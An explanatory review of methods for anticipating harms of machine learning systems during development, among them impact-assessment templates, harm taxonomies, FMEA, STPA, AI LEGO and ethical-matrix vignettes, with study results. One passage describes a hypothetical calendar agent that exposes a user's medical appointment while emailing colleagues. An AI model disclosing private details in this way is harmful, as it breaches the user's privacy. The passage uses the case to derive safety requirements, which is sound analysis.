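# Finding unexpected harms while machine learning systems are being built: how practitioners are prompted, and how the results are measured

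## What harm identification involves, and what developers list without help

In harm identification, developers list the bad effects a machine learning system (software that learns its behaviour from data) could have on people once it is in use. They do this while building the system. Companies require such lists for internal reviews, at least one large research conference has required them with submitted papers, and sites for sharing models leave a space for them in each model's documentation. Developers who get no help beyond the request tend to write little, and to write about the same few things. Researchers study methods for drawing out the harms they would otherwise miss.

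### Terms, and an example

A harm is a bad effect on a person, group or society that a system causes or contributes to. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and keeps the word "risk" for the size and likelihood of a harm. A failure mode is a particular way a system or one of its parts can go wrong. It may not lead to harm, and harm can also occur without a failure. An incident is a recorded real event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

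A stakeholder is anyone the system affects. Direct stakeholders use the system or are the people it makes judgements about, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. Indirect stakeholders are easy to forget and are often the ones harmed. Li and colleagues reviewed 499 reported incidents involving generative AI and found that most had harmed people other than the user. An earlier count of 639 incidents across AI in general found the opposite, so who is harmed more often seems to depend on the technology.

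Suppose a property company trains a model to schedule lift repairs across its many buildings. The model uses each lift's trip count and logged faults to rank the lifts for upcoming repair visits, with busy lifts first. An engineer on this project who had to name its possible harms might write "late repairs" and "missed faults".

Both entries are sensible, but they describe failure modes and neither mentions a person. Users of Farsight, a tool that shows developers news of past incidents, also tended to start from technical faults. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) opens with a story about such a scheduler. (RAI is short for "responsible AI", the industry's name for this kind of work.) In the story, one employee depends on the building's accessible lift. Hardly anyone else uses it, so the model keeps putting off its repairs until the lift breaks down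 with him inside. The model worked as designed, so a search for malfunctions would probably not have found this harm.

A team lists possible harms after settling what the system is for and before deciding on safeguards and tests. Microsoft's internal standard places the assessment at the point where a team defines the product's vision and requirements. The team needs to know the system's purpose first because harms depend on use. A slow repair, for example, has different consequences in a hospital than in a warehouse. Tests come later because they depend on the list. A team that has never thought about the accessible lift has no reason to measure repair delays for it separately.

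Identifying harms this early is difficult. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) quotes Collingridge's 1982 dilemma: while a technology is easy to change, nobody can foresee why it should change, and by the time the reason is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Repeating harm identification reduces this problem somewhat.

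### The static guides

Researchers who test a new way of prompting practitioners to identify harms usually compare it with a document that is the same for every project. Two such documents come from Microsoft and one from a review of the academic literature.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) is a form of 17 pages. A team describes its system and each intended use, then fills in a table with ten numbered rows for stakeholders and a column each for benefits and harms. Three fairness goals follow:

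- **F1, quality of service**, applies where people from different demographic groups might get better or worse service, and where building the system differently could remedy this.
- **F2, allocation of resources and opportunities**, applies where outputs directly affect who gets what in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare.
- **F3, minimisation of stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs**, applies where outputs describe or depict people, cultures or society.

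For each goal that applies, the team names the stakeholders, the demographic groups it will prioritize, and how each group might be harmed. It enters "N/A" for the other goals. Later pages have boxes for predictable failures and misuse, and a closing table lists all the harms with initial ideas for mitigating them. Reviewers sign off before development begins. The team must review the form at least once a year, and also when it adds a new intended use or moves to a new release stage.

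For the lift scheduler, F3 is "N/A". F2 probably is too, unless getting to one's desk counts as a matter of employment. F1 applies, because people who cannot use the stairs would get worse service than others. But the form leaves the cell for demographic groups blank, so the team has to think of those people without help. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide*, which accompanies the form, gives a worked example about allocating hospital beds and staff, and marks the parts that a team should fill in together.

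Harm Modeling is a looser exercise. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* sets out its first steps. Teams consider what each stakeholder values, how the technology should benefit them and how it could hurt them, and the range of stakeholders is wide: bystanders, future generations, even historic buildings and sacred places. They then write each harm as a sentence on one of four patterns. For the lift scheduler the results might look like this:

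| Pattern | Lift example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | If the company ranks repairs by usage, a wheelchair user could lose access to the upper floors for weeks. |
| Unintended use | If a building manager used the ranking to choose which lifts to close, elderly residents could find themselves stuck at home. |
| System error | If a lift's trip counter stopped working, passengers could be riding in a lift that no engineer has checked. |
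| Misuse | A landlord could use low rankings as cover for neglecting a block he wants to empty. |

A writer who follows these patterns has to name somebody who suffers, which "late repairs" does not do. To prompt further ideas, Microsoft supplies a worksheet with ten types of harm under four headings: risk of injury, denial of consequential services, infringement on human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. The team rates each type for severity, scale, probability and frequency. Microsoft's newer documentation describes harms modeling as an "informal framework" and compares it to security threat modeling, in which engineers work out in advance how an attacker might get in.

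The academic guide is a harm taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for prompting people or for sorting what they have listed. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, built theirs from 172 articles and frameworks. They coded every harm these sources described, then clustered and merged the codes over three rounds, with a practitioner who knows little about harms in mind as the main user. The result has 20 categories under five themes:

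- **Representational harms** are beliefs about social groups, in a system's inputs or outputs, that reproduce unjust hierarchies. The six categories include stereotyping, demeaning and erasing a group.
- **Allocative harms** arise when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that are already worse off. The categories are opportunity loss and economic loss.
- **Quality-of-service harms** arise when a system works less well for some groups than for others. They cover alienation, extra labour and the loss of a service or benefit.
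- **Interpersonal harms** are damage to relations between people or communities, including violence that technology makes easier.
- **Social system harms** are effects on society at large, such as misinformation, greater inequality and environmental damage.

The accessible lift belongs under quality of service, as a lost service. Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they drew mainly on scholarly work with a largely Eurocentric outlook and left out the writing of community advocates. They also warn that a taxonomy can hinder its users' imagination by steering them away from whatever it omits. Boyarskaya and colleagues had made a similar complaint about checklists, which tend to be too general to reflect differences between applications.

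### What developers write down

The largest record of developers' own lists comes from Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. A model there can have a model card, a short document describing what it does and its limitations. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and related subjects. Only 64,116 cards, or 14%, had such a section. In an October 2022 snapshot, the share was 17%.

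About 85% of the sections had no substance, nearly always because the developer had left the default template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, about four per card, with much copying between cards. After setting aside duplicate cards and merging similar entries, the researchers had 2,863 unique risks from 2,672 cards. Many of these were vague, such as a warning that the model "makes mistakes".

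Rao and colleagues then compared the developers' concerns with 967 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which compiles what researchers have written, and with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which draws on news reports. They used a language model to do most of the sorting; on a sample of 50 developer risks it agreed with human labels 84% of the time. Discrimination and toxic content made up 44% of what developers mentioned, and the system's own failures and limitations another 37%. In the incident data the same two categories came to 27% and 24%. Developers were therefore worrying about real problems. They had little space left for anything else:

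| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The gap between the harms developers list and those in incident databases is widest for malicious use, followed by privacy. Most malicious use incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which alone account for 15% of all incidents. The incident figure for socioeconomic harm is probably too low to compare against, because the databases record single events and, as Li and colleagues point out, seldom include harms that build up over months or years.

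The percentages in the developers' column count every mention, including copies, so a few popular cards whose text others reused have a large effect on the figures. People who upload a general language model also often don't know what others will do with it, which may be why they write only about bias and accuracy. The cards are good evidence of what developers publish, but weaker evidence of what the same people would say about a product of their own.

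In the first half of a smaller study, an experiment on stories, Nahar and colleagues had 29 practitioners assess their own projects against one of Microsoft's fairness goals. With only the form to help them, they spent five to eight minutes on the task and named 1.3 to 1.5 harms each, on average. Six people left the section blank.

### Too little imagination, or too little interest

Boyarskaya and colleagues conjecture that lists of harms are short because of what the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke called "failures of imagination", in which people picture the future as less complex than it turns out to be. They studied 35 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which in 2020 required authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact. Some authors counted only war or mass disaster as harm. Some left the matter to the engineers who would later apply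 the method, or blamed malicious users in advance. Several writers of theoretical papers considered themselves exempt. Better statements covered a range of stakeholders and openly admitted uncertainty. Boyarskaya and colleagues report these themes without counting how common each was.

The rival explanation is that people do not try to identify harms. Nahar and colleagues reached it through a 2023 field study at a technology organisation, where they had gone to improve its procedures for responsible AI. They spent about 22 hours observing three meetings of the governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist. They also interviewed people from both the governance and project sides.

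The organisation already had templates, training and active coaching, but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and filled in only what she needed for her immediate task. Another said she would use the assessment forms only if someone made her. One team completed its forms after the fact, to show clients. In the project meetings that the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked one data scientist about it directly, the immediate reply was that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

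The study covered one organisation, and the researchers relied on notes because they could not record. They observed meetings and working sessions, where talk of deadlines may leave less time for other topics. Still, people had prompts in front of them and passed over them, which a shortage of ideas does not easily explain.

The two explanations are hard to separate. Nahar and colleagues suspect that press coverage had taught these data scientists to equate responsible AI with bias by gender and race, so a project involving neither seemed to raise no concerns. If so, their narrow idea of harm caused their lack of interest. The engineer with the lift scheduler could similarly reason that it can't be unfair because its data contain only trips and fault codes, and nothing about people.

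The model cards suggest that some developers put little effort into identifying harms, while others try but miss some. An untouched template looks like indifference, or at least haste. A developer who writes a risk section that covers bias and accuracy but not fraud has made an effort and still missed something. Prompts with new categories or examples may help developers who are already trying, but the others need a reason to read them.

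### Frontier developers

Better resources do not seem to solve the problem. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, describe their plans for catastrophic risks in documents called frontier safety frameworks. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and note that most such risk management is still voluntary.

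*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means a framework never mentions the practice, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. The risk identification criteria cover classifying known risks, looking for unknown ones and modelling how a risk would turn into harm. The median score on these criteria was 16%, and scores ranged from 7% (Cohere, Naver and Microsoft) to 32% (OpenAI).

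Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four areas of risk, typically chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI. Most give no reasons for leaving others out. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on finding new kinds of risk. Amazon and G42 indicate that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions possible tests for "emerging risks". None of the 12 describes a process for discovering a category of risk not already on its list.

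Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and low scores against nuclear industry practices are not very surprising in such a young field. They also graded only what the frameworks commit a company to do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but received no credit because the assessors could not tell whether the practice had continued. Anthropic's scores are based on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

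## Working from the system: failure analysis, hazard analysis and stage-by-stage checklists

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants look for dangers by dividing a description of the system into parts or stages and asking the same few questions about each one. This is slow, but it gives an analyst more places to look once the obvious ideas have run out. Researchers have tried two of these methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on machine learning. A newer tool, AI LEGO, applies a lighter version of the idea to the stages of an AI project.

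### Failure Mode and Effects Analysis

Safety engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s. The analyst fills in a table, one row per failure mode. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, describe the steps as follows:

1. List the functions of the system, or the steps of a process.
2. For each function, list the ways it can go wrong. It might stop altogether, work only partly, overshoot, or do something nobody intended.
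3. Write down the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Write down the cause and score how likely it is to occur, from 1 to 10.
5. Write down the controls by which somebody would notice the failure, and score detection from 1 to 10. Here 10 means that nobody is likely to notice.
6. Multiply the three scores. The product is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first.

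Two rows for the lift-repair model might look like this, with scores invented for the illustration:

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Count each lift's trips | Put lifts in order for repair visits |
| Failure mode | The counter on a busy lift misses trips | A little-used lift never gets near the top |
| Effect | Repairs come late and passengers queue | The lift breaks down with a wheelchair user inside |
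| Cause | Ageing sensors | The ranking ignores who depends on a lift |
| Control | Monthly check against the motor's running hours | Complaints to the building manager |
| Severity | 4 | 9 |
| Occurrence | 9 | 2 |
| Detection | 4 | 8 |
| Risk priority number | 144 | 144 |

A team that sorts its table by the product will rank a common nuisance and a rare but severe accident equally. A simple remedy is to review every row with a severity of 9 or 10 first, whatever its product. The product also doesn't show who is harmed, or whether it is the same person every time.

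A small error in a guessed score can also change the product a lot. If the team raises the occurrence score in row B from 2 to 3, the total jumps to 216, whereas a one-point change in row A, from 9 to 8, only lowers that row's total to 128. One point matters most for rare events, which are usually the ones a team has the least data on. Multiplication also treats an 8 as twice as bad as a 4, which nothing in the scales supports.

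Row B depends on how the engineer words the function. If the engineer had written "rank lifts by trips and faults", the model would have performed that function perfectly, and there would have been no failure to enter. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers such cases by defining unintentional failures as outcomes that are "formally correct but completely unsafe". It lists 11 kinds of deliberate attack and six kinds of unintended failure, which a team can use to start filling in the failure-mode column. "Distributional shift", for example, might prompt the engineer to ask what happens when a model trained on office blocks starts scheduling repairs in a hospital. But the entries are mostly technical, and the team still has to work out whom each failure could harm.

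### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

STPA is based on an accident model that Nancy Leveson proposed in the early 2000s. She argued that accidents in complex systems often result from interactions between parts, people and organisations, so an analyst who studies each part separately will miss these causes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) summarises the method in four steps, which are easiest to follow with the lift model.

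A loss occurs when something a stakeholder values is disregarded or violated, such as when a tenant who cannot use the stairs cannot get to work. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to the loss, such as the building's only accessible lift running with a fault that nobody has scheduled for repair. The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts of the system that the team can influence.

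The analyst draws a **control structure**, a diagram showing who or what directs each part of the system. Commands, or "control actions", run down the diagram and feedback runs back up. The model sends a ranked list to a dispatcher, the dispatcher sends engineers to the lifts, and the lifts send trip counts and fault codes back to the model.

**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways each command can go wrong: the controller never gives it, gives it when it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it too long or stops it too soon. An example of the first is *the model does not recommend the accessible lift for a visit while the lift's faults are accumulating and the building has no other lift that takes a wheelchair*. A full entry names the controller, the command, the type of error, the circumstances and the hazard.

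**Loss scenarios.** The analyst then looks for ways this could happen. The model's data may have no field for accessibility. The building manager may receive complaints but have no way to pass them to the dispatcher. Or tenants may avoid the unreliable lift, which lowers its trip count and leads the model to rank it even lower. Each scenario suggests a requirement, such as a visit to a building's only accessible lift within three days of a fault.

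In the last scenario, the counter is accurate, the model ranks lifts as its designers intended, and the dispatcher follows the list. FMEA would lead an analyst to this harm only if someone had already thought of the ranking as a failure. An STPA analyst starts from the loss and asks which commands could cause it, including commands that are correct by the system's rules.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, describe an imagined AI agent, a language model that can operate other software. It manages a calendar and has tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues, and in doing so reveals the appointment, even though all three tools worked as designed.

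To anticipate such cases, Doshi and colleagues list what each stakeholder values and define a corresponding loss. The user values privacy, which a leak would compromise, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice, which a delay would deny them. The analysis therefore sets two requirements: emails must contain only the essential details, and every change must promptly trigger a notice to everyone attending. An analyst who thought only of the user might have banned the emails, which would have prevented leaks but left the others without prompt notice. Doshi and colleagues then wrote the requirements as formal rules and tested them in a mathematical model of the agent. The model produced leaks until the rules were added, after which the software found none in the limited sequences of steps it searched. They had not yet built the software that would enforce the rules on a working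 agent.

### What practitioners thought of the methods

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), the lead author interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Most were researchers, reviewers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA using a car tyre as an example and STPA using a new surgical technique, taking about five minutes for each. The interviewees then had about ten minutes per method to talk through how they would apply it to a system they had already assessed.

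The practitioners liked the structure of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Many already ran informal exercises to imagine bad outcomes, and a few noticed that FMEA resembled these. They could readily name failure modes, such as a chatbot that responds badly to zip codes in poorer areas, but doubted that they could name them all. They wanted the effect column to specify who or what is harmed, and they wanted guidance on how far to protect the company's interests as opposed to the public's. Scoring would probably be hard too, since one research scientist, speaking about risk assessment in general, said it is often impossible to tell whether a concern is 10% or 90% likely.

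STPA appealed to the interviewees because it begins with stakeholders and losses. One thought the diagram would help limit a search that could otherwise go on forever. Others worried that boxes and arrows would represent social relations badly, or did not know where to draw the boundary for something like ecological harm. Neither method seemed easy to apply to the inside of a large model, where functions have no clear borders, or to a general-purpose model with no defined use.

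The interviewees expected their own employers to be the main obstacle. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and STPA in particular needs several teams to cooperate. One product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". Some would consider STPA only after seeing concrete evidence that it worked.

An earlier study of eight practitioners concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. The 30 interviewees were more favourable, but they had only just been introduced to FMEA and STPA and did not complete an analysis with either. Their answers are useful for judging whether teams would try these methods, but provide little evidence of how many harms the teams would find. Rismani and colleagues also point out that neither method can settle whether a system should exist. An analyst could use either one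 to make software that classifies people by gender slightly safer, without addressing the objection that this judgement should not be automated at all.

### Counting what each method finds

*Beyond the ML Model* applied both methods to text-to-image software, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The researchers gathered information from workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who develop or evaluate text-to-image models. The lead author then carried out an FMEA and an STPA at each of three stages, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

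| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with content filters | 14 | 16 |
| A film-maker using the product for a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

The columns' equal totals of 47 do not show that the methods are equally productive, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units. The same person did both analyses, so ideas could carry over from one to the other. The lists were also deliberately incomplete. For instance, the STPA at the first stage covered only four of the six control actions in the diagram.

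Of the 22 failure modes in data preparation, 12 had clear social or ethical implications and the other 10 concerned matters like image quality. Both methods revealed a problem that the researchers had not seen discussed elsewhere. A filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups, and the product might then not recognise words that artists from those groups use. Only STPA led to entries about the people building the product, which would not appear in a list of the filter's own faults. For example, the responsible AI team might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them.

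*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis on conventional safety software. In fault tree analysis, an analyst works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students were trained in the three methods and worked in three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods to identify software safety requirements, with a different system each time: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

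| | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of requirements found | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Average share of requirement types covered | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Average time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

On these figures, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took about 23% longer, so the extra time does not account for the whole difference. But every group merged its members' ideas into one list, so each average comes from only three lists.

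Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find. Here the total is only what the three methods found between them, so a requirement that all the groups missed would not affect the scores. The unrounded averages add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers credited each requirement to only one method. The students were beginners, and software requirements for a train door cover a narrower range than harms to society. The result is a reason to expect more from STPA on machine learning systems, but it is weak evidence of how much more.

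### STPA and frontier AI

Frontier developers have shown little sign of adopting these methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of established hazard analysis on frontier AI is still limited. Most existing standards for managing AI risk were written for narrower systems.

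The method seems to carry over to different kinds of machine learning. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied it to a linear model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The main steps worked in all three cases, but needed adapting to how opaque and autonomous each system was and how complex its outputs were. Gathering the information took effort. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months.

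Language models could reduce this labour by drafting parts of the analysis, but the drafting tool is then another system to examine. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools. It identifies hazards that an analysis of the aircraft or medical device alone would miss, including an unlogged call to the model, a changed system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

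### AI LEGO

STPA works best for somebody who can see the whole system. In many companies the developers understand the model, while product managers and designers know more about its users. In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a web tool for handing a plan from developers to product managers and designers. They first interviewed eight practitioners, who complained that planning documents were too technical or too scattered for colleagues to question. All eight preferred a layout divided by development stage over a plain description.

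In AI LEGO, a developer drags a block onto a canvas for each stage and fills it in with the help of a prompt. Wu and colleagues mention eight stages but name only seven: problem formulation, task definition, dataset construction, model definition, training, testing and feedback. The missing stage is probably deployment, because the checklist question for feedback is about deployment. A product manager or designer then opens each block and sees a question. One question for problem formulation is whether the problem is ethical, and one for testing is whether the performance metrics are sufficient. A designer reviewing the lift scheduler might notice at the testing stage that the developer plans to measure only the average repair delay, and ask whose longer delays that average would hide.

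The full version also includes simulated personas. The reviewer describes people the system might affect, or has GPT-4, a language model, invent them. GPT-4 then reads the development plan and responds as a chosen persona. Wu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to express the persona's concerns and left the reviewer to name the harms.

The researchers tested AI LEGO with 18 practitioners in six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer who did not know one another. Each developer wrote three plans, using a different tool for each: the full AI LEGO, a version without personas, and a Google document containing Microsoft's Harm Modeling guide as an editable table. The order of the tools varied between teams. The plans were for systems that generated images, detected gunshots, screened résumés, allocated vaccines or set credit limits, all based on real incidents with the names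 removed. The product manager and designer reviewed the plans separately. They had about 15 minutes per plan and stopped when they ran out of ideas.

| | Document and Harm Modeling | AI LEGO without personas | Full AI LEGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of harms per reviewer | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Median likelihood, from 1 to 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.25 |

All the differences in the number of harms were statistically significant. Two of the researchers rated the harms without knowing which tool had produced them, and agreed only moderately before discussing their scores. They judged harms from both versions of AI LEGO more likely to occur than those from the document, with no significant difference between the two versions. Severity did not differ significantly between any of the tools, but with only 12 reviewers, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

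The baseline is low but believable, because practitioners in Nahar and colleagues' study had named only slightly fewer harms in a shorter session with one of Microsoft's forms.

Moving from the document to the version with blocks and checklists but no personas increased the number of harms found by 1.8, and adding personas increased it by another 1.9, so each step accounts for about half of the gain. Almost all of the improvement in likelihood came with the first step.

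That first step, however, gave reviewers clearer plans as well as new questions. Several reviewers complained of jargon and inconsistent structure in the plans written as documents, but none did with AI LEGO. Some of the additional harms they found may therefore be due to the developer's worksheet rather than the reviewer's checklist. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give reviewers the same plan with and without the questions.

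The gain from personas is also hard to interpret, because GPT-4's reactions already contained concerns about the plan that a reviewer could reword and add to the list. The count does not distinguish these reworded concerns from ideas that the reviewer had after reading about the persona. Most reviewers said the personas helped them see other points of view, and one said they brought up labour markets and financial effects that were otherwise easy to overlook. But one designer was uneasy about relying on the generated text without doing her own research.

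The counts also include items that are not strictly harms. Wu and colleagues asked reviewers for design choices that could lead to harm, and their examples include innocent people wrongly implicated by a gunshot detector, a poorly chosen accuracy metric, and a feedback form with only a thumbs up or down. The last two are closer to failure modes. A checklist organised by development stage is likely to produce such entries, because reviewers are asked about each part of the plan before anyone has asked whom that part affects.

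## Crossing stakeholders with system errors: ethical matrices and vignettes

An ethical matrix is a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each kind of problem. The analyst goes through it cell by cell, and so has to consider how each problem might affect each stakeholder. Bioethicists devised the matrix for farming. AI researchers later changed the columns and had crowd workers and language models fill in much of the table.

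### The matrix in farming

Medical ethics has a well-known set of four principles for doctors: do no harm, do good, respect the patient's autonomy, and be just. Mepham (2000), in *The role of food ethics in food policy*, adapted these to new food technologies. He merged the first two into "well-being" and crossed the resulting three principles with four groups, because a change in farming affects far more than one patient. His main example was bovine somatotrophin, a genetically engineered hormone that farmers in the United States inject into cows every two weeks to raise milk yields by 10–15%. For this case, Mepham, Kaiser and colleagues (2006), in *Ethical Matrix Manual*, give a grid along these lines:

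| | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy farmers | Adequate income and working conditions | Freedom to manage the farm | Fair trade laws |
| Consumers | Safe food | Informed choice | Affordable food |
| Dairy cows | Welfare | Freedom of behaviour | Intrinsic value |
| Wild plants and animals | Conservation | Biodiversity | Sustainability |

Each cell states what respecting that principle would mean for that group. The analyst then judges whether the hormone would make the group better or worse off in that respect, often on a scale from −2 to +2.

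Schroeder and Palmer (2003), in *Technology assessment and the 'ethical matrix'*, found the matrix useful for collecting relevant facts. They cite a European Commission report which concluded that animal welfare seemed to have played no part in the American decision on the hormone, although the hormone makes painful udder infections more likely. With a row for cows in the matrix, these infections would have been hard for a committee to overlook.

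They found it much less useful for weighing the facts, since the grid gives no way to compare a cow's pain with an extra dollar for a farmer. Adding up the scores does not help, because two trivial benefits would then cancel one serious injury. Mepham and colleagues call adding scores a "serious misuse" of the method.

### Errors as columns

For AI systems, O'Neil and Gunn proposed in 2020 that the columns could also hold technical matters such as accuracy, or particular errors, such as false positives (the system detects something that is not there) and false negatives (it misses something that is). With errors as columns, the analyst considers what would happen to a particular person if the system made a particular mistake, rather than what a principle requires for each group.

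In the lift scheduler's case, a false positive is a needless visit to a sound lift that the model ranked near the top, and a false negative is a missed visit to a failing one. The rows might be the employee who depends on the accessible lift, the other tenants, the repair engineers, the dispatcher and the building manager. Missed visits are the obvious danger to the employee, but needless visits can harm him too, because the engineer has to switch the lift off to inspect it. If that happens at four in the afternoon, the employee can't go home until the inspection is over. Few people would think of this harm without the matrix, since a needless visit seems to waste only the engineer's time. Once somebody has written it in the cell, it is easy to prevent by inspecting a building's only accessible lift outside working hours.

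An analyst has to go through every cell to find the few as interesting as this one. The analyst is also guessing about other people's lives. O'Neil (2023), in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, describes a version with less guesswork, which her company uses to audit algorithms. The auditors choose one specific use of the system, ask each group of stakeholders how it could fail or succeed from their point of view, and then measure which concerns are real and urgent. Subgroups with different concerns get their own rows. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* gives the example of lighter- and darker-skinned people and a facial recognition system. These interviews take time, and a team with only a rough plan may not yet know whom to interview.

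### AHA!: vignettes for every cell

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, built the first automated version. AHA! stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI", and it uses vignettes, short hypothetical situations of the kind social scientists use to study judgements about events they cannot stage. (A matrix can also supply the material for longer stories.) The procedure has six steps:

1. A practitioner describes the planned system in a sentence or two.
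2. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests stakeholders after seeing one example of such a list, and a person edits its suggestions.
3. The practitioner chooses the problematic behaviours that will form the columns.
4. The software writes an unfinished vignette for each cell.
5. Crowd workers and GPT-3 complete the vignettes.
6. The practitioner reviews the harms, which somebody may first sort into categories.

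A vignette for the lift cell might be: "Imagine you are an employee who uses a wheelchair. If the system flags your lift for a visit it does not need, you may be harmed because..."

Buçinca and colleagues chose the second person after crowd workers seemed less engaged with vignettes about a named character. They also learned to state what the system's output would lead to. In an early vignette, they did not mention that a manager would be notified about a toxic email, and people and GPT-3 both wrote about ways to misuse the system instead of the consequences of its error.

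The researchers tested AHA! on five imagined systems, which scanned employees' emails for toxic language, removed toxic posts from social media, diagnosed a disease, screened job applicants and assessed loan applications. Each had at least 11 stakeholders, including indirect ones such as an applicant's family. The columns came from four either/or choices, which make 16 combinations:

- The error is a false positive or a false negative.
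- It happens once or repeatedly.
- It is egregious, or the vignette leaves its severity open.
- The vignette names a type of harm, such as financial strain, or leaves this open too.

Three crowd workers completed each vignette, and GPT-3 completed each one three times. About 40% of the crowd's responses failed the researchers' checks and had to be replaced. Some were gibberish, some were copied from Wikipedia, and some workers had submitted the task in under five seconds. After screening, 98 trusted workers remained. The final data contained 4,113 completions from the workers and GPT-3 combined. A full grid with six completions per cell would have produced about 6,000, so some cells must have been left out or lost.

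Two of the researchers sorted the completions into more than 50 types of harm under eight broad categories. They judged only 7% not meaningful, because the text either made no sense or described no harm. Crowd workers wrote nearly two-thirds of these, even after the screening.

The 7% figure is based on a lenient standard, since a completion could count as meaningful without being specific. For example, "it is bad things to the loan applicants" passed. The researchers put such answers in a separate subcategory, "underspecified or repeated harm". They also did not rate how likely or serious any of the harms were.

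### Which variations mattered

A useful column should bring out different harms from the other columns. Buçinca and colleagues tested this by comparing how completions were spread across the broad categories.

False positives and false negatives led to clearly different harms in the two systems for detecting toxic language. Missed toxic messages more often exposed people to demeaning language, while false accusations more often led to the loss of jobs, money or opportunities. The harms from the two kinds of error differed somewhat in hiring. The difference was borderline for disease diagnosis, and there was none for loans.

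Naming a type of harm predictably changed the results for all five systems, because asking about financial strain produces more answers about money. Naming the harm is useful to a team that already suspects it, but less useful for finding one that nobody suspects.

The other two variations made no detectable difference anywhere. This does not show that repeated errors do the same kinds of harm as single ones, because the vignettes barely distinguished the two. In the social media scenario, the "single" version mentioned "a post" and the "repeated" version mentioned "posts", a difference that a hurried crowd worker could easily miss. Buçinca and colleagues suggest trying a stronger cue, such as the word "often".

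### The crowd and the model

The researchers then counted how many different subcategories of harm each source had found for the average stakeholder:

| System | Crowd | GPT-3 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning employees' emails | 13.7 | 14.1 | 19.2 |
| Moderating social media | 13.9 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| Diagnosing disease | 8.2 | 7.7 | 11.0 |
| Hiring | 11.1 | 10.9 | 13.6 |
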